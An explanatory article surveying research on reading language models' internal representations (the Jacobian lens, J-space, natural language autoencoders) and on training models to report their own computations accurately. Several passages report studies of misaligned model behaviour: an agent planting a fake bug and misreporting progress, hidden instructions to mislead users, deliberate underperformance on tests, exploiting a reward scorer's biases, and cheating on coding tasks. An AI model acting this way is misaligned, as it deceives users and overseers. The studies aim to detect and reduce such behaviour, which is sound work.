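The logit lens, which turns intermediate activations into words, often produces gibberish in earlier layers because they represent things differently from later ones. The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference.

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ on some token t. Change it very slightly, and measure how the stream at the final layer changes, both on that token and on later ones. A matrix called a Jacobian holds all these effects. Gurnee and colleagues computed it across 1,000 ordinary texts and took the average:

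J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over texts, tokens t, and tokens t′ at or after t

To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then convert the result into word scores, as the model does after its last layer:

word scores = W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ)

Here "norm" is a rescaling step and W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging matters because a "spider" activation might lead the model to say "eight" in a question about legs, but in most other texts it would lead the model to talk about spiders.

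*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website Hugging Face, applies both lenses to a 34-layer Gemma model as it reads "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

The lens provides one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so by mixing enough of these directions we could reproduce almost any activation and learn nothing from it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Any activation can then be split into its J-space part, which is the nearest such mixture, and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation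 in activations, and it has recognisable content only from about 38% of the way through the network. In the last few layers, the lens mostly gives the next word.

### The part of a concept that reaches speech

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". The swap changed the answer, so the representation influenced what the model said. The paper contrasts this with a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

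The lens selects these directions for their effect on words, so a link between them and speech is expected. The researchers therefore ran a harder test with concept patterns that they made without the lens, using Lindsey's method for the bread pattern. Only 6% to 7% of a typical pattern's variance lay in the J-space. They swapped one concept for another using either this small part or the remainder, scaled to the same strength. The small part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. When they also held the relevant J-space directions at their normal values, the remainder had no effect.

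The researchers got a similar result when they injected the two parts and asked the model to name the injected thought. So most of what a network represents about bread may play no direct part in its ability to say "bread". However, they had begun the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the experiment tested whether the model could name the thought, not whether it could notice it.

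### Using Spanish without consulting "Spanish"

The most revealing experiment used short passages that never named the language they were written in. The researchers swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another, and gave the model several tasks. These are the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
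| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question followed the swap on nearly every trial, but the swap had little effect on the other two tasks. The lens detected the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks. A concept can therefore be present in the J-space during a task that doesn't use it there.

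In other cases, the information is missing from the J-space until a question requires it. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While Claude was just continuing one such text, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't change where the line ended. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

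Similarly, a person fluent in a language uses its grammar without thinking about it, but can often answer a question about a sentence's tense by turning her attention to it. Dehaene and Naccache describe the line-length result as the same information passing "from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand". Capacity is also limited in both people and Claude. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

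But asking doesn't always make information accessible. The shoppers in the stocking experiment denied that position had mattered even when the researchers asked them about it directly. Claude could report its line count because the network held the count in a form it could convert into a word, but a cause of the model's behaviour may not exist in such a form.

### Reasoning with words it never says

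To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens found "spider" in Claude's middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the swap with 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate fact. The answer changed to match the new fact in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

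The spider direction might have worked only because it already partly encoded the answer, "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate fact with swapping the answer. Swapping the fact took effect earlier, typically by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the network uses the fact before it has the answer.

Mental arithmetic gave the clearest sequence. Opus 4.5 had to complete (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing the intermediate results, 21 and 42. In the lens's list, 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 slightly later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

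The model can also use the same direction to answer different questions. When the researchers swapped France for China, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. They extended the test to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, so the network may process small numbers partly outside the J-space, or in a form the lens doesn't capture.

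The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. On most tokens of ordinary text, its predictions changed much less than on the reasoning questions. But when the removal covered enough layers, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate fact fell almost to zero, and it summarised and translated worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its reasoning. Written steps can evidently replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

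### Reporting results without the procedure

If a model can report 21, 42 and 49, an observer can infer that it added, then multiplied, then added again, just as we can infer many of people's strategies from their intermediate results. But the observer can't tell from these numbers how the network got 21 from 4 and 17. It might have recalled the sum, or combined a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did even though it described carrying the 1.

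Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Nanda writes that the lens finds the variables a network stores but shouldn't be expected to reveal much about how the network computes them. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space shows a gap between what a model can access and how it actually works, much like the gap in people, though they say researchers have not yet documented this well.

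A model can sometimes report a strategy if the strategy is one of the variables. In another experiment, Claude saw a series of past choices between A and B that ended in A, and read that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, then reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped the directions for these words, the model's choice reversed.

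This is closer to reasoning about strategy than anything in the arithmetic example, because the network represented what to do next and acted on it. But the prompt already contained both options and an instruction to choose between them, so the model didn't have to detect that its method was failing or come up with another one.

### Does the J-space contain self-monitoring?

Dehaene and Naccache look for two abilities in a machine. Global availability means being able to select a piece of information and use it flexibly. Self-monitoring means being able to gather information about oneself and use it in reasoning, which includes detecting one's own errors and knowing what one doesn't know. On their theory, a machine with both would be conscious. Many philosophers would dispute that, but the distinction is useful either way. They find "clear indicators" of global availability in Claude and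 only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring.

Some of those signatures come from tests of whether Claude could control its thoughts. When it copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" but also "thinking" and "focused", which describe the mental task. When Claude was told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept usually appeared anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of these trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept.

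Gurnee and colleagues don't conclude that Claude noticed its own lapse, because they haven't shown that the failure caused these words. An instruction to suppress a thought might bring failure to mind whether or not the suppression works. Comparing trials in which the concept appeared with trials in which it didn't could help settle this, but the concept almost always appeared.

Another result looks like monitoring without control. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became much more prominent in the J-space than when they began the reply with a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the rejected option and never returned to the one it preferred. It didn't express the objection present in its internal states,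 although it could have put it into words.

An experiment inspired by Dehaene and Naccache provides better evidence of control. Claude read a passage that hinted at France, with croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the France direction from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. The network apparently used that early representation to hold back the obvious answer. However, the task only required the model to control its answer, not to judge the method that had produced it.

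### Changing what a model would say if asked

If a network reasons with states that it could put into words, teaching it to say different things about a situation should change how it behaves there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude, but did not train it on how to do the tasks.

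The researchers did not ask the model to reflect in the tests that followed. In one test, the model played an agent that had failed to find a software bug, planted a fake one, and now had to summarise its progress. Training reduced its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the J-space, and when the researchers removed 176 directions of this kind, the score rose to 0.22.

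In a second test, the model had hidden instructions to mislead users. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the new content raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have had another source. Nanda liked the experiment but thought many theories of how language models work could have suggested it. The experiment also doesn't show that the reflections were accurate. The model learned to give principled answers, but no one checked them against what it had been computing when it was interrupted.

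### What the lens can miss

The lens finds only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words that a reader has to combine. The lens also lists concepts without their relations, so it could show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the network connects them. This is a serious gap when studying strategies, because a strategy is mostly the order of its steps. *J-Space* also notes that the lens can miss anything that a network represents in a form unsuited to speech.

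The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three colleagues raise a related doubt in the same set of commentaries. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form a single system. The lens picks out directions that have large effects on later words, so it may not be surprising that those directions influence much of the network. Some might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, through largely separate mechanisms. A model could then report many of its intermediate results without having any one place where it could weigh them together.

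Nanda's team also tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with mixed results. The experiments with several languages worked, but swapping concepts had only a weak effect on what the model reported. On questions with an unspoken intermediate fact, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the fact, so the test didn't show that Qwen used the fact as a step. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed. Nanda thinks the team's mistakes or Qwen being a weaker model could explain this, but for now the evidence for the orderly sequence of 21, 42 and 49 comes from Claude.

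Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, which let the team find something that an English vocabulary might have hidden. On ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that at first reads like prose, the lens showed phrases meaning "what does this mean". Suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading, though the team chose its examples by hand. These tokens might indicate that the model hasn't yet understood a sentence, which would be a form of monitoring, or just that the sentence is ambiguous.

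### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder avoids the limit of one token per concept by describing an activation in full sentences. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2026. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original:

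score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions read like explanations, and Anthropic announced the method as a way to turn Claude's thoughts into text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score can't support that reading, because a description can identify a state without explaining what it does. They imagine a description in which a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, removing the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, wouldn't change the score.

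Their argument is conceptual, but some of the developers' measurements support it. Removing a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related subject also hurt it more than removing an unrelated false one, as you would expect if the score rewarded closeness to the subject rather than truth. The rate of invented details didn't fall during training. The test covered only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with that text.

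The developers acknowledge that the descriptions can be wrong and treat them as hypotheses to check by other means. One description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's internal state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

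Šekrst and Geld want researchers to apply this kind of check to claims about purpose. They would edit the claim about softening bad news and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score didn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model then breaks bad news more bluntly.

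## Can training make self-reports more accurate?

Developers mostly train language models to give good answers and rarely reward them for describing themselves correctly, so their poor self-reports might come partly from a lack of training. When researchers train a model on questions about itself that have known answers, its accuracy usually rises, sometimes dramatically. It is harder to tell whether the trained model is reading its own state or has only learned what correct reports tend to look like.

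### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In the experiment that comes closest to testing reports of a strategy, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters. Each character chose between two things of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth, which differed on five features. For every character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. A positive weight means that the character wants more of a feature, and a negative weight means less. The character picks the option with the higher score:

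score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + w₅v₅

Here w is a weight and v is the feature's value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One question was which of two central vacuum systems Jason Bourne would prefer. The table uses the study's two options, but the weights and ranges are invented.

| Feature | Option A | Option B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Weight | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
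| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.66 | −50 | +33 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +0.15 | +40 | +6 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +0.40 | −90 | −36 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +0.40 | +70 | +28 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | +0.20 | +10 | +2 |

Option A leads by 33, so the correct answer is "A". The weights were random so that nobody would guess preferences like this Bourne's, who likes noise and weak suction. The models were given 50 choices for each character but never the weights.

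The researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weight it gave each feature. They then asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each feature, so it couldn't work out the answer by looking back at its choices. Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
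|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained only on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

For the new characters, the models relied on their own assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The improvement shows that the training helped with more than the weights the researchers put in. But an outsider with common sense could guess many of these preferences, so the models may have become better at guessing sensible weights. The first three rows are stronger evidence of self-knowledge because common sense would not have helped with those.

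The question also revealed the form of the strategy, since it described the model as weighing five features and asked only for the weights. A model that first ruled out noisy machines and then compared the rest could not have reported that strategy. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, since causal bypassing could also explain the accurate reports.

### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

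Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, and then described itself as risk-seeking. Others learned to write insecure code, or to steer a user into saying a secret word.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open-weight models. Adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations worked about as well as training. For insecure code, models with the added pattern described themselves accurately 87% of the time, compared with 85% after training. But the patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither produced many accurate self-descriptions when used in the other's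 setting. The models had therefore not gained a general ability to examine themselves.

The self-descriptions about risk may also be a case of causal bypassing. One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A pattern that makes a model favour risky options could easily make it favour the word "risk" too.

Researchers have also trained models to report such tendencies. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made these versions state their habits. They tested it on 56 other versions that had been trained not to report their habits. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their habit correctly at least once.

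"At least once" is a generous standard, because the adapter also made models report habits they didn't have. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported something of this kind in 33.0% of replies, but comparable models without the habit did so in 15.8%. The adapter was better at revealing habits that a model had acquired after the adapter's training than habits already present in the original model.

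In a test especially relevant to strategy, researchers used a model they had trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. The training gave the model dozens of habits with one purpose. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of 52 habits but never stated the purpose, which readers could have used to predict many of the habits and would otherwise have to work out for themselves.

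### Learning to explain one's own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about what happens inside a network. In the first task, they inserted an activation pattern where an input word would normally go, and the model had to describe what kind of text produces that pattern, such as the names of cities. In the second, the model had to predict how replacing some of the activations would change an answer. For example, "Paris is the capital of" normally leads to "France", but activations copied from a sentence about Rome might change that to "Italy". In the third, the model had to predict whether removing a hint from an exam question would change the answer, and to what.

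The table shows how often each model's prediction about Qwen3-8B was completely right.

| Model making the prediction | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B also needed less data to learn to describe its own activation patterns than Qwen needed to learn to describe Llama's. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own. Qwen's final scores were also lower than Llama's.

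This advantage probably comes from activations that share a format. The earlier Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1's patterns about as well as Llama 3.1 did. A much larger Llama model did worse, but improved a great deal when the researchers first taught it to translate between the two models' activations. Song and colleagues' doubt about very similar models applies here too. Still, not needing this translation gives a network a practical advantage in reading its own activations. Li and colleagues also kept the model under study fixed while they trained a copy to explain it, so strictly speaking, the copy was describing itself as it was before that training.

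The result for hints seems to conflict with the finding that models were no better at predicting the effects of other prompt changes on themselves than on each other. The task may explain the difference, since a single-letter answer is much easier to work out in one forward pass than the longer answers in real conversations. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier training to explain behaviour had generalised only narrowly, for instance from one hint format to another. Their own training, on varied real cases, carried over to hints even though it included none.

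Training a model on explanations of its own predictions improves its self-reports more reliably than training it to do the task better. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on explanations built around their own predictions with models trained on the correct answers. Training on the explanations made the models' self-explanations more faithful in most settings, while training on the correct answers often made almost no difference and sometimes made them less faithful.

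### Teaching a model to detect injections

Lindsey suggested that a little training might remove much of the difference in how well models notice injected concepts. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B to notice them. The injection affected only the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward into its reply. Before training, the model usually answered that an AI model can't detect thoughts, and it succeeded in 1 of 240 trials.

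Fonseca Rivera trained a language model to detect injected concepts, using 40 concepts and an equal number of examples with no injection, and then tested it on 20 new concepts. The model detected and named the concept 85% of the time at the weakest of four injection strengths, but only 55% of the time at the strongest, where it often got stuck repeating "I detect". It gave no false alarms in 60 trials.

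The model's results on new concepts show that it had learned more than a list. But the training taught it to reply with a stock sentence ending in the concept's name, so it may have learned to convert an activation pattern into a word, much as Llama did in Li and colleagues' study. Fonseca Rivera accepts that this could be sophisticated pattern-matching without self-awareness. Some of the improvement must also have come from teaching the model to stop denying that it could do the task.

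In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained three Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection. They averaged the results over many layers and injection strengths.

| Model size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 16.8% | 28.3% |

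The smallest model improved most, but only when it trained on real concepts. Training on random patterns raised its score to just 14.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Hahami and colleagues also asked the models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task the models had not been trained on. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which the researchers describe as generalisation. Guessing would give 50%, so training had only brought the model up to about chance on average. At the most favourable layer and strength, its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the skill transferred under some conditions. Rubin and colleagues found that even an untrained network contains an easily read trace of which sentence someone has altered. Training may have taught these models little more than how to read that trace.

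### Do the reports follow the model when it changes?

A model that had merely memorised correct reports would go on giving them after its behaviour changed. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this to test for imitation. Their method is a form of interventional training, in which a model learns from the effects of deliberate changes. They asked Qwen3-8B exam questions with and without a hint and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. Then they trained it to predict these results, with a penalty for drifting away from its original answers:

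loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

Here λ sets the size of the penalty, which reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, so some of the training examples no longer described what the model did. In 79% of these cases, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour rather than the outdated example. The figure was 82% for predicting whether a moral judgement would change if the user told the story in the first person, and 63% for predicting whether a refusal depended on who the user claimed to be. If the model had only been imitating its training examples, its explanations should have matched the old behaviour.

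The penalty was essential because, without it, the model drifted further and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

The researchers also copied the model's activations on one question into its run on another. Changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. So the explanation seems to reuse much of the computation that produces the answer. This resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed, and it has the same limits.

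*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) reports that networks that learned from interventions on themselves became better at predicting the effects of changes they had not yet tried. Their predictions were more accurate when the training data matched each change with its true effect. Acting on these predictions also led to better decisions. Most of this research doesn't test that link between self-knowledge and control. But the networks failed to learn about synergy, where parts have an effect together that they don't have separately. This could seriously limit their understanding of strategies, since the steps of a strategy usually depend on one another.

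### Could another model learn the same reports?

If accurate self-reports depend on a model's access to its own computation, another model given the same training should report on it less accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) tested this with an "observer", an extra role within Qwen3.6-27B that shares the ordinary assistant's weights and activations and answers questions about it. Training rewarded the observer only for being right about the assistant's behaviour.

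The tests included flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks.

| Who judged the assistant's behaviour | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after the same kind of training | 0.877 |
| An outside model that read the conversation | 0.828 |
| The assistant, without special training | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's examples | 0.684 and 0.647 |

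The gap between the first and last rows may overstate the evidence for privileged access. The two larger models did worse than the outside model that had no such training, so the examples may have suited them badly. The outside model is a fairer comparison, and the observer's lead over it is much smaller. On one of the five tests, the observer only matched the best alternative, and on another it did slightly worse.

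The researchers then trained the observer to reason in writing before it answered. This raised its AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, still below the 0.907 it achieved by answering immediately. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of answer required different scoring, but there is no sign that longer reflection gave the observer better access to what the assistant had done.

### Do choosing and reporting share machinery?

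Even an accurate report may not come from the process it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for a link between the report and the process. They repeated the experiment with characters and random weights on Qwen3-32B, training the model only on choices.

| Training steps | Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | Correlation of its reports with its choices |
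|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it weighed the features. It learned to report this without any training on reports. Siegler and Stern saw a similar delay in children, who used an arithmetic shortcut before they reported it. Smaller models in the same family never learned to report accurately how they weighed the features. Two of them gave reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth, and the researchers can't explain why.

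The change seems to involve where the network stores the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained weights layer by layer and found that the later version relied on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it. This fits the limit on depth in transformers. They also retrained a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

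The researchers then tried to identify accurate reporters without reading their reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one adapter on top of the early version and one on top of the late version. They scored how much each component of an adapter mattered for choosing and for reporting, then compared the two sets of scores. A similarity of 1 would mean the same components mattered in the same proportions, and 0 would mean no relation. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

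They checked this by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of an adapter's effect. So choosing and reporting appear to share components in these models.

If this method works more widely, it could help with reports that nobody can check. Researchers can't yet use it to judge an individual model, because the scores of the two groups overlapped. A model with a low score might also be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through an unrelated mechanism. Since all the accurate reporters in this comparison used the later version as their base, the scores may partly reflect something else that changed between the versions. Even with shared machinery, a report may not cover the whole procedure.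 These models reported the weights, but the prompt again supplied the idea of weighing five features.

### Changing the behaviour to fit the description

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training language models for self-consistency in general. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They would add a score, φ, for how well a model's answers to related questions fit together:

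objective = ordinary training score + λ × average φ

One of those answers can be the model's description of itself. Suppose a model says it ignores hints from users but actually follows them, so φ is low. Training can raise φ either by changing the description to "I often follow hints", which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or by changing the behaviour until the model does ignore hints, which they call self-alignment.

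They see uses for both. Li and colleagues also suggest fitting a model's behaviour to its explanations when these set a good standard, even if they describe the model inaccurately. For example, a model that wrongly says it ignores misleading hints would improve if it learned to ignore them. But φ alone doesn't show whether the description or the behaviour has changed. If a model says it always agrees with users, the same training could make it more agreeable. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training amplified sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also warn that a model could score well by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

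People can make their descriptions true in the same way. Suppose the multiplying student wrongly says that when multiplying by 25, she always multiplies by 100 and divides by 4, and from then on she does. Her description is now accurate, and others can use it to predict what she will do, but this doesn't show that she could identify the method she used before.

Researchers testing whether training has improved a model's self-knowledge have to keep its behaviour as steady as they can. Li and colleagues did this by describing a fixed model, and Guo and colleagues by penalising drift. Researchers can also give the trained model its old tasks again. If it behaves as before and its once-inaccurate reports now match, the training has changed the reports. But if its behaviour has changed, at least some of the new accuracy may come from the behaviour now fitting the description better.
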